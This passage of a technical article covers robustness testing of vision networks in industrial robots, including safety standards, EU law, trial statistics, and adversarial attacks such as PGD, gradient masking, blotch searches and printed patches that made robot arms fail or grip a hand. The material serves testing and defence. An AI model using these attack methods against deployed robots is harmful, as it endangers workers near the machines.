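*Robustness assessment of deep neural networks*, a handout from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains that some uncertainty remains however well a team trains the network, for example when two different situations look alike to the camera. Designers can reduce this remaining uncertainty only at the level of the whole system, for instance by adding sensors. The handout recommends planning for this early in development.

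Robots whose models output movements directly need the same separation. Kube and colleagues conclude that making these models suitable for industry depends less on isolated benchmark successes than on building safety, robust perception and real-time operation into systems that others can audit.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level covers a range of average frequencies of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave people unprotected. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million. The standard also sorts circuits into categories by structure. In category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function.

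Earlier editions of ISO 10218 required level d and category 3 for all of a robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition largely drops this rule, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety software company. Part 2 in particular now has an informative annex that lists the safety functions of a complete robot installation and assigns a level to each.

*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-control maker KEBA, instead lists level d with category 3 as one of three permitted minimums. The other two use safety integrity levels, a parallel grading system, and one of them limits dangerous failures to 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. The two accounts may concern different parts of the standard, because IDEC, a maker of safety components, lists a binding annex on the performance of safety functions in Part 1. An engineer would have to check the standard itself for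 each function.

A vision network fits poorly into this scheme. The hourly figures in ISO 13849-1 describe random hardware faults, because they come mainly from component reliability and circuit structure. A network can make a wrong prediction even when all the hardware is working. It will normally repeat the mistake whenever it receives the same image, so its error rate depends on how often such images occur, and component data sheets don't give that rate. ISO 13849-1 deals with design and software faults through rules for development and testing, but those rules were written for software whose intended behaviour a programmer can specify line by line.

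### What EU law requires, and from when

The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It requires an independent body to assess certain products before sale, but doesn't ban machine learning from safety functions. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, includes among these products "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Parltrack's copy of the summary also lists machinery with such systems built in. Both entries apply only where the system ensures a safety function, so a network that just finds screws shouldn't trigger them.

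It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, argues that it does, because the system learned its behaviour, regardless of when. The regulation's text somewhat supports the narrower reading, since it refers to hazards that arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. A manufacturer who wants to use a frozen network in a safety function should settle the question with an assessment body first.

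The regulation requires that faults and logic errors in any control system do not lead to hazardous situations. Systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must allow it to be corrected at all times. Where the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet one of these objectives, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

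Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no error rate or perturbation budget, so even where it applies, engineers must choose both themselves.

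Article 15 of the AI Act was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery from August 2027. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products governed by sector laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products on that list, and Article 15 is not one of them.

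The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect all the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and ensure a consistent level of protection. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer can meet the corresponding requirements by following the standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

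A critical response in Social Europe argues that AI performs a growing number of safety-critical functions in machinery and that its failure can kill. Whether the change weakens protection depends mostly on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own rules require manufacturers to deal with foreseeable malicious attempts from January 2027, though these rules don't mention adversarial examples.

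The new requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. A machine component qualifies only if it is a safety component and the machine needs independent assessment. If a frozen network falls outside the "self-evolving" entries, it could therefore also fall outside the new requirements.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system used only for automation or efficiency does not fulfil a safety function, but a system still counts if its failure endangers people or property. A system that finds screws for a fenced-off robot is therefore unlikely to qualify because of the risk of injury, but it is less clear whether the risk of damaging goods would make it qualify. An error detector could qualify more easily than the network it monitors if its maker intends it to prevent harm.

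### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a network fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs a run so long that a network with a failure rate of $p$ would complete it without failing at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

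The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is nearly −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. To show that it damages fewer than one laptop in 1,000, a robot must handle about 3,000 laptops without damaging any. If it damages one, the number rises to about 4,700.

Small test sets can't show that an error rate is very low. Even if the laptop cell's screw network made no errors on its 25 standard and 125 badly lit test images, the 95% upper confidence limits on the share of images with an error would be about 11% and 2.4%. The Panasonic robot missed 6 of 3,070 screws, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4%. That limit assumes the screws count as independent trials, which may not be true of repeated images of one test gauge.

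The same formula works for hours. Supporting a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of performance level d, takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one machine running day and night. The stricter limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that KEBA reports would take about 770 years.

A hundred machines could finish the million-hour test in three and a half years if they all used the same network under the conditions the claim covers. If engineers retrained the network for a new colour of screw, they would have to restart the count unless they could show that the earlier hours still applied. The machines would also have to record every dangerous movement, including those made while nobody was nearby, because counting only injuries would miss most of them.

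The practical case for keeping safety functions away from the network is that showing they are reliable enough would take a test of several centuries, which nobody can run before selling a machine. A claim about damaged laptops needs only a few thousand trials, which a factory can run.

Even 3 million hours of testing would not show how well the system resists an attacker. If one sticker design in a billion fools the network, a tester who tries 3 million random designs has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failure, and can then correctly report that fewer than one random design in a million succeeds. But an attacker doesn't choose at random, and with the model file may be able to calculate a design that works and use it on every laptop. The formula assumes that the trials and later use draw from the same mix of images, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption.

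The part of the requirement that concerns attacks should therefore name a position, a budget and the methods that the tester must try. For the laptop cell, a requirement might look like this (illustrative values):

| Result of the error | Limit without an attacker | Limit with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Arm misses a screw and stops | 1 in 200 screws (about 600 failure-free trials) | None |
| Screwdriver hits the casing | 1 in 1,000 screws (about 3,000 failure-free trials) | No success for the agreed attacks, with the model file and a sticker of up to 25 cm² |
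| Arm moves with a person in reach | Separate safety function at level d | The same safety function, which ignores the vision network's output |

Passing the attack test in the second row would show only that the agreed attacks failed, and a better attack might still succeed. A misleading sticker on a laptop has no effect on the safety function in the third row, but that function needs its own protection against tampering.

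### What accident records show about robot vision

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in South Korea killed a man who had come to check whether it was working. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking. The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) reported the same failure without the word "apparently". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the Telegraph article.

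Police contradicted this account the same week. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes the head of investigations at the local police station, who described the robot as a simple machine for moving boxes onto pallets, without advanced AI. A second officer, speaking anonymously, said that security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, and that this probably triggered the robot. The officer denied outright that the robot had confused a person with a box. The police were still considering technical defects and human error, so these reports don't establish the cause.

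If the second officer was right, the sensors responded to a real box, and an error detector checking the answer "box" would have found no error. The danger was that the arm could move while a person was within reach, which a separate safety function is meant to prevent.

Other cases involve sensors or controls, but not a vision network. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a 2015 death at an American water-bottling company, where torn plastic wrapping often obstructed the sensors of driverless forklifts. In Queensland, a robot arm reactivated in January 2025 and broke three of a worker's ribs. The court summary from the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor cites a lack of isolation, which means cutting off a machine's energy before anyone approaches it.

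Official records rarely contain enough detail to count vision errors. *Accident Search Results*, from the American workplace safety agency OSHA, lists accidents under the keyword "Robot" with a date, an industry code and a one-line description. One entry reads "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm", so a reader can't tell whether the robot had a camera. Another concerns an employee who died of natural causes. A low count of vision errors in such a list could mean that these errors seldom hurt anyone, that few robots near people use vision networks, or that investigators didn't record the cause.

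Injury records are even less suited to finding attacks. If a sticker made an arm miss its target, the factory would probably record a stoppage or a broken part, and it might blame a dirty lens if it had stored no images. Injury records therefore can't show whether anyone has attacked the vision of a working factory robot, and engineers have to use laboratory tests to learn what such an attack could do.

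## Measuring how easily the robot's vision is fooled

The fastest way to attack a vision network is with a program that has access to the network's parameters and perturbs recorded images. A search that uses only the network's outputs takes far more computing time, and trials on a real arm take days of someone's work. Tests on recorded images can cover thousands of images but leave out the camera and the arm. Hardware trials include both, but published trials often make only 20 or 50 attempts per condition.

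### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method changes every colour value once, by the full budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can follow the curvature that a single step ignores. It starts from a recorded image, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats a short loop:

1. Calculate how the network's error measure $J$ responds to each colour value.
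2. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $J$.
3. If a value is now more than the budget $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, reset it to the nearest allowed value.

The third step is the projection that gives the method its name. Written as $\Pi_\epsilon$, it turns the loop into one line:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

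Suppose a red value starts at 120 on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and each move is 2. After four upward moves the value reaches 128, and the projection keeps it from going higher. If the gradient then changes sign, the next move takes the value back to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the value to 128 in one step and stopped.

After running the loop on every test image, the tester can calculate the robust accuracy. A better attack could lower this figure but never raise it, so the measured value is an upper limit. Researchers have run gradient attacks on images from the iCub humanoid robot as well as on benchmark photographs.

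With an object detector, the tester also has to decide what $J$ should measure. An attack meant to cause missed screws lowers the confidence of every box near a screw. An attack meant to cause misplaced boxes pushes their coordinates away from the true ones. A network may resist one of these attacks and fail under the other, so a single robust accuracy can't cover all four types of error. The tester should count errors after the software has discarded weak and overlapping boxes, because the arm acts only on the boxes that remain.

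### Why to raise the budget step by step

Measuring robust accuracy at only one perturbation budget can give a misleading ranking of networks. Suppose network A is right on 60% of images at a budget of 4/255 and 10% at 8/255, while network B is right on 45% and 30%. A team that tests only at 8/255 will choose B, even if the changes it worries about are closer to 4/255. A plot of accuracy against budget shows both results, along with the accuracy on unaltered images at a budget of zero.

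The plot can also be used to check the attack. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same mid-grey square, so the network must give them all the same answer. If three labels are equally common in the test set, at most a third of those answers can be right. A curve that levels off at 70% therefore means the attack has stopped working.

### How a falsely good result arises

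PGD needs a usable gradient, and a network can lack one without being any harder to fool. Multiplying all the screw classifier's raw numbers by 100 turns 4, 2 and 1 into 400, 200 and 100. The largest number is still the largest, so the classifier labels every image as before, including every adversarial example. But the softmax score for *noscrew* is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The usual error measure, the negative logarithm of the correct label's score, then has a gradient of exactly zero. PGD has no direction to move in, so the tester records a robust accuracy as high as the accuracy on clean images.

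Researchers call this gradient masking. Some real defences have a similar effect to multiplying by 100. If the software rounds colours to a few levels before the network receives them, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is again zero. If the software resizes each image at random, the gradient points in a different direction on every run, and the steps partly cancel.

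Several symptoms should make a tester suspicious:

- The accuracy stops falling as the budget grows.
- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- Random noise, or an attack that doesn't use the parameters, fools the network on images where PGD failed.
- The accuracy keeps dropping when the tester allows more steps or new starting points, which means that the attack hadn't finished.

The third symptom is especially informative because an attacker who has the model's parameters can also use any method that works without them. A white-box test should therefore never find fewer errors than a black-box one.

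AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, builds some of these checks into a fixed procedure. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth tries coloured squares at random without using gradients, so it still works when the gradient is zero.

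One of the two PGD versions also replaces the usual error measure with a ratio of differences between raw numbers. In its simplest form, the ratio is the correct label's number minus the highest number among the other labels, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest numbers overall. If the correct label has the highest number, the ratio is 2/3 both for 4, 2 and 1 and for 400, 200 and 100, so multiplying the numbers by 100 no longer hides how easily the model is fooled.

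AutoAttack is designed for classifiers, so a team testing a robot that uses an object detector has to assemble an equivalent set of attacks itself. For a classifier with three labels, the team has to adjust AutoAttack, because the standard version uses a form of the ratio that requires at least four labels. The four attacks are also fixed, so they may miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. For example, an attack on a network with an error detector has to both fool the network and evade the detector.

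If the team is more concerned about stickers than about altered camera data, it can run the same kind of loop but change only a small area of the image. This test is still digital, so it leaves out glare, print errors and awkward viewing angles.

### A guided search on three screw-finding networks

A robot builder who buys a vision network may not have its parameters. Isaku and colleagues designed PROBE, their blotch search, for this situation.

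Seven numbers describe each blotch: the column and row of its centre, its radius, the softness of its edge, and the amounts it adds to blue, green and red. PROBE tries to minimise the average confidence of the correctly labelled detections, their average IoU with the true boxes, and the size of the blotch, all at the same time. An object without a correctly labelled detection counts as zero in both averages.

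These aims conflict because a bigger blotch usually does more damage, so no single blotch is best. PROBE therefore uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II to collect good compromises. It starts with 40 random blotches and discards any that another blotch beats on at least one aim and matches or beats on the others. For example, a blotch of size 0.01 that lowers the confidence to 0.4 and the IoU to 0.8 beats one of size 0.02 that lowers them to 0.5 and 0.8. A third blotch, of size 0.05, lowers them to 0.2 and 0.7 and survives because it does more damage, even though it is larger. The algorithm then mixes and slightly alters the survivors' numbers to make new blotches, and repeats the process for 500 generations.

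The search takes 20,000 runs of the network per image. Isaku and colleagues repeated it ten times on each of 802 images, which comes to about 160 million runs. If each run takes 5 milliseconds, one graphics card would need more than nine days. A PGD test with 100 steps on 1,000 images needs only 100,000 gradient calculations.

They tested three YOLOv11 networks from the Danish Technological Institute and compared PROBE with a random search that had the same number of runs:

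| Network | Training images | Failures, PROBE | Failures, random search | Failures, PROBE, on 25 unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| origSCDM | Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% |
| noscrewSCDM | Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% |
| fixtureSCDM | Extended with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% |

PROBE also found smaller blotches that cause errors than random search did. For origSCDM, their size was 0.0112 with PROBE and 0.0152 with random search. A size of 0.0112 is about that of a blotch that covers 2% of the image at half strength. Testing with random blotches therefore overestimates how large a blotch must be to cause an error, much as testing with random pixel noise overestimates how much noise is needed.

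The percentages are shares of the final blotches, not of images. Each image has 400 final blotches, 40 from each of ten searches. A rate of 26.3% could mean that about 105 of the 400 cause errors on every image, or that all 400 cause errors on roughly a quarter of the images and none do on the rest. Many final blotches also survived the search because they were tiny, not because they harmed the prediction. So the rate is useful for comparing networks or search methods, but it isn't the chance that a mark on a laptop will cause an error.

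The 802 images came from the networks' own training sets, which probably makes the networks look more robust than they are. All three failed more often under PROBE on the 25 unseen images than on the training images. The unseen images also allow a fairer comparison, because every network was tested on the same ones, whereas the main test of fixtureSCDM used only 71 images from its own collection. fixtureSCDM still did best on the shared images. But 25 images is a small sample, and the 10,000 tests on them, with 400 blotches per image, are not independent.

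The two networks also made different types of error. For origSCDM, each set of 40 blotches caused on average about 7.2 wrong labels and 2.0 conflicting answers. For fixtureSCDM, the most common error was a misplaced box, at about 2.7 per set, and missed objects were negligible. Replacing origSCDM with fixtureSCDM would therefore reduce the number of errors, but more of them would send the tool to the wrong place.

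PROBE doesn't look for marks on bare casing that the network would mistake for screws. It centres every blotch on or within five pixels of a labelled object, and its objectives reward only harm to correct detections. A team worried about a screwdriver hitting the casing would need a fourth objective, such as the confidence of false boxes.

### Blotches that fool other networks, and small shifts that count as correct

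Isaku and colleagues also applied the blotches designed for each network to the other two, using the same 25 images. Of the blotches designed for noscrewSCDM, 29.8% made origSCDM fail, while 16.6% of those designed for origSCDM made noscrewSCDM fail. Only 0.8% of the blotches designed for origSCDM and 2.4% of those designed for noscrewSCDM made fixtureSCDM fail.

Engineers can therefore keep old blotches and run them on each new version of a network as a quick first check. Isaku and colleagues recommend this, but warn that passing doesn't show the new version to be robust. In their tests, blotches designed for the other two networks gave fixtureSCDM a failure rate of at most 2.4%, while blotches designed for fixtureSCDM itself reached 15.2%.

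A blotch can also worsen a prediction without making it formally wrong. For the blotches that left every prediction formally correct, the researchers measured how much the confidence and the IoU changed, and counted a change of more than 0.05 in either as a violation. For origSCDM, 17.8% of these blotches violated the confidence limit and 10.5% violated the IoU limit. The figures were 9.8% and 17.5% for noscrewSCDM, and about 1% and 0.02% for fixtureSCDM.

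In one example from Isaku and colleagues, the IoU drops from 0.92 to 0.78. For a 34-pixel box that slides sideways, the error grows from about 1.4 to 4.2 pixels. At the Panasonic robot's scale of 0.2 mm per pixel, that is an increase from 0.3 mm to 0.8 mm, which is just beyond the screwdriver's tolerance. Isaku and colleagues leave the threshold to people who know the task, and for a screwdriver the obvious choice is a distance in millimetres.

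PROBE adds its blotches to image files. Nobody has reported putting one on a real laptop and watching the arm.

### A printed pattern on a UR10e

*Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that ended with a gripper closing on a person's hand. The arm was a UR10e, the same model as in the laptop cell, with an Intel RealSense camera above the gripper. It ran an application that an industrial company had developed to demonstrate AI in industry. A visitor holds out a card, a YOLOv3 network detects it, and the arm follows it. The gripper closes once the card's position has stayed the same for two seconds.

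The researchers printed an adversarial patch and attached it to the card. The two-second rule made their task harder, since a pattern that caused only a brief error would have had no effect. The untargeted patch only had to make the robot miss the card, while the targeted patch had to make it mistake the hand for the card and grip it.

| Attack | Successes on the robot | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
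| Untargeted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68% to 99% |
| Targeted at the hand | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9% to 49% |

With only 20 trials, the true rate at which the gripper reaches the hand could be from one attempt in eleven to nearly one in two. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable for a machine that works next to people. In the other 15 targeted trials, the gripper neither reached the hand nor took the card properly.

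Jia and colleagues don't report how often the robot missed a card without a patch. This baseline matters for the 90% untargeted success rate, but less for how often the robot gripped a hand, since a working card picker should hardly ever do that. In some of the untargeted failures, the network drew a correct box but the gripper still didn't take the card, possibly because the patch made the predicted position jump about too much for the software to issue a stable command. The untargeted success rate doesn't distinguish an arm that hesitates, which is a nuisance, from one that grips a hand, which is a hazard.

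The arm had 14 safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on joint speed and force. They allowed the researchers to run the trials with people, but they didn't prevent the wrong grip, since limiting the gripper's force doesn't change what it grips.

The attacker had the network's parameters and knew how the software turned detections into commands, but could not change any program. The researchers needed only 50 photographs of different cards and people at different distances to design the patch. They did not try to disguise it, so an attentive operator would probably have noticed it.

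They had also tested the patches on 30 recorded images. The targeted patch worked on 23% of the images and in 25% of the hardware trials, and the untargeted patch worked on 100% of the images and in 90% of the trials. These rates are similar but not directly comparable, because any shift of the card's predicted centre counted as a success on the recorded images. The average shift was 445 pixels in an image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, but the smallest was half a pixel, which is too small to affect a gripper.

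### Patches against vision-language-action models

Recent hardware attacks mostly concern vision-language-action models. These produce no boxes, so researchers count how often the robot completes its task.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, ran the largest clearly documented trial. They used a ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA, an openly available model, and placed a printed patch 18 cm square in the workspace, facing the overhead camera. The robot attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it:

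| Task | Success without patch (95% interval) | Success with patch (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% (58% to 84%) | 12% (5% to 24%) |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% (43% to 72%) | 8% (2% to 19%) |

The intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the drop. The attacker in this study has less information than in earlier work, since the method uses only the first part of a run. But the method still needs numbers from inside the model, and it gets weaker if the observed part is very short. In simulation, patches based on 30 camera frames led to failure in 73.8% of attempts at one group of tasks, compared with 33.4% for patches based on 10 frames.

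Success rates of 72% and 58% without any attack would make this robot unsuitable for most factories. Failures without an attack also make the simulated results harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues count every failed attempt as a successful attack, including those that would have failed anyway. They report an attack success rate of 86.6% on the longest tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenVLA failed 46.3% of its attempts at the same tasks with no patch.

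The hardware trial also lacks a control with a harmless picture. An 18 cm print is large and unfamiliar, so a robot might fail whatever is printed on it. Two studies included such a control in simulation. Han and colleagues used an ordinary-looking picture, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a random pattern. The latter study tested world action models, which both choose movements and predict how the scene will change. The table gives average task success over the four LIBERO task groups.

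| Model | Study | Attacker's access | No patch | Harmless patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Han and colleagues | Outputs only | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| π0-FAST | Han and colleagues | Outputs only | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
| FastWAM | Liu and colleagues | Parameters | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | Liu and colleagues | None; patch designed on FastWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |

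For FastWAM, more than half of the drop in success comes from having any patch in view. In one group of tasks, success was 55% with the random pattern and 58% with one of the two optimised patches, so optimising that patch did no additional harm on those tasks. For LaWAM and π0-FAST, a harmless patch had little effect, and the optimised pattern caused nearly all of the drop.

In simulation, an ordinary picture lowered OpenVLA's performance by 16 percentage points. If such a picture had affected the ROKAE arm about as much, most of the 60- and 50-point drops that Wang and colleagues measured would still be due to the pattern. This is a guess based on simulation, though, and another 50 trials per task with a plain print would have settled the question.

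### Attacks without the robot's own parameters

An attacker who had only FastWAM made a patch that cut LaWAM's success by 62 points, so keeping the model file secret may not protect a robot. As with classifiers, shared features may explain why the patch transferred. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared two vision-language-action models and found that a linear function of one model's image features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the other's. They designed a patch to exploit what the models share.

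Researchers disagree about how well such patches transfer, or at least the results depend on the pair of models. When Han and colleagues tried the same method on π0-FAST, 26.0% of attempts failed, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary picture. Researchers who test a rival method may not tune it as carefully as their own, so the low figure isn't conclusive.

Their own attack sends many trial images to the target model and observes only the movements it returns, instead of relying on transfer. It needs roughly 200,000 queries per patch in the standard setting, so an attacker would need a copy of the model or prolonged access to one, which is plausible for a model that anyone can download. The attack also uses an image generator to keep the patch looking like a normal picture, so an operator might not find it suspicious.

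Han and colleagues report a "physical" failure rate of 79.3% for these patches on OpenVLA, but this too comes from the simulator. They call it "physical" because they designed the patch on a model trained with real-world data. Their only evidence from a real robot comes from one task, in which a Franka arm puts a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop, because nothing else changed. However, they do not report the number of attempts, so this test does not provide a failure rate.

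In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a texture for a ball 6 cm across instead of a flat print, again without using the models' parameters. On a real two-armed Aloha robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with a model called RDT, and from 60.2% to 28.4% with Pi0. The paper doesn't state how many real attempts these averages include, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. It also doesn't compare the ball with a plain one, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the texture and how much from having a ball there at all.

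The results offer a check on the simulator. On the same five tasks, the ball reduced RDT to 46% of its normal success rate in the simulator's easier setting and to 41% on the real robot. For Pi0, the figures were 49% and 47%. The simulated robots succeeded more often without the ball, but their proportional loss was similar.

The objects in these studies differ greatly in size. The patch on the ROKAE arm's workspace covers 324 cm², and the one that Liu and colleagues simulated covers 625 cm², 25 times the area of the largest sticker in the illustrative requirement for the laptop cell. The ball has a cross-section of about 28 cm², close to that sticker's area. The effect on the model depends on the share of the image that the object fills, and a tester should ask for a curve showing this relationship, like the one Han and colleagues provide. In one simulated task group, with access to the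 model's parameters, a patch filling up to 1% of the image had a modest effect. The failure rate was 77% when the patch filled 2% of the image and 99% when it filled 5%. A cell designer could use such a curve to decide how close to the camera a foreign object may come.

### What these tests can establish for a factory

None of these hardware trials took place on a working production line. The card picker was a demonstration, and the other arms did tabletop tasks that a factory would seldom need. The trials show that a printed object can change what a real arm does, including an industrial one, but they don't provide a failure rate for a different cell with its own lighting, camera position and network.

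A team testing its own robot cell can use recorded images to compare versions of the network and find out which errors are easiest to provoke. It can use gradient attacks if it has the network's parameters, or a search such as PROBE if it doesn't. A failure on a recorded image is a real weakness of the network, but the arm might still operate correctly. The perturbation may look different to the camera once printed, or a later step may reject the result, as the two-second rule would reject a brief error.

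Only a trial on the cell itself includes all these steps. If a sticker never misleads the arm in 20 attempts, the formula for failure-free trials gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on its success rate. The limit falls to 6% after 50 such attempts, and getting it below 1% takes 299, or about 15 hours of robot time at three minutes each. Results from one sticker apply only to that sticker, so the team should spread the attempts over several designs, positions and laptops.

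A useful trial for the laptop cell would mix three conditions in random order: no sticker, an ordinary sticker of the same size, and one designed to mislead the network. The ordinary sticker is the control missing from the trials on the ROKAE and Aloha robots, and adding it takes almost no extra work in a cell that handles used laptops. For each attempt, the team should record whether the arm stopped, skipped a screw, hit the casing or moved outside its normal area. A single count of failed tasks would not distinguish a robot that freezes from one that drives a screwdriver into a screen.

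## Scoring each prediction for the chance that it is wrong

An error detector needs a score for each prediction that tends to separate wrong predictions from correct ones. Engineers can compute this score from the network's output, repeated runs on the same image, the network's internal activations, or maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction. The software raises an alarm when the score crosses a cut-off, which engineers choose in a separate step.

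Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is scored as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong predictions have confidences of 0.6 and 0.9, and two right ones have 0.8 and 0.95. The wrong prediction has the lower confidence in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the score ranks most such pairs in the wrong order.

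The benchmark comparisons used classifiers. In an object detector, each score belongs to a predicted box, so a screw the detector misses has no score. These scores can flag a wrong label or a misplaced box, but finding missed screws requires a different check.

### Confidence, and why it is often too high

Using the network's own confidence requires no extra computation because the network already produces it. Two related scores use the same output. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest raw numbers. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is near zero when one label has almost all of the score and rises as the score spreads over several labels.

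*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how well these scores find ordinary mistakes. Its classifier, a common convolutional network called ResNet-18, got 9,292 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, and entropy's was practically the same. The 5,000 most confident answers contained only 8 errors. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident answers removed 425 of the 708 errors.

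The network's confidence was too high as a probability of being correct, though. It averaged 0.981 on 1,000 images kept out of training, which would imply about 19 errors, but the network made 76.

The usual training method encourages this. It minimises the negative logarithm of the correct label's score, which keeps falling as that score approaches 1. The network can therefore reduce this error even on training images it already labels correctly, by making its raw numbers larger. By the end of Gogulapati's training run, the error averaged 0.0068, which corresponds to a typical score of 0.993 for the correct label. The network produces similarly large raw numbers for new images, which it labels correctly less often.

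A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions with a confidence near 0.9 are right. To measure the mismatch, testers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. If 800 of 1,000 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.95, and the other 200 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052. Gogulapati's network had an error of 0.049.

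The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant chosen on held-out images. Dividing the screw classifier's 4, 2 and 1 by 2 lowers its confidence in *screw* from 0.84 to 0.63 without changing the predicted label.

Temperature scaling makes the confidence easier to interpret but hardly helps to find errors. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested it on 16 combinations of network and dataset in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, and the average AUROC was 0.876 with and without scaling. Finding errors depends on how the score ranks predictions, which is separate from calibration. A network that gave every image a confidence of 0.92 and was right 92% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors.

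Calibration measured on one set of images also holds only for similar images. When Kalita and Singh tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. Confidence can also be too low. A classifier whose final layer had been trained for only 50 steps was right on 79% of images, but its mean confidence was 25.5%.

An attack makes confidence an even worse guide to errors, because it usually makes the network very confident in the wrong label. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 classifiers with PGD at a budget of 8/255. The AUROC of confidence for telling attacked images from clean ones was 0.023, so in about 98 of 100 pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image had the higher confidence. Rejecting predictions with very high confidence would discard the network's best predictions on clean images, and an attacker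 could avoid rejection by stopping at a more typical confidence.

### Disagreement among networks or repeated passes

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different starting values. The system averages their predictions and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the result may be wrong. Five networks need roughly five times the computing time and memory of one.

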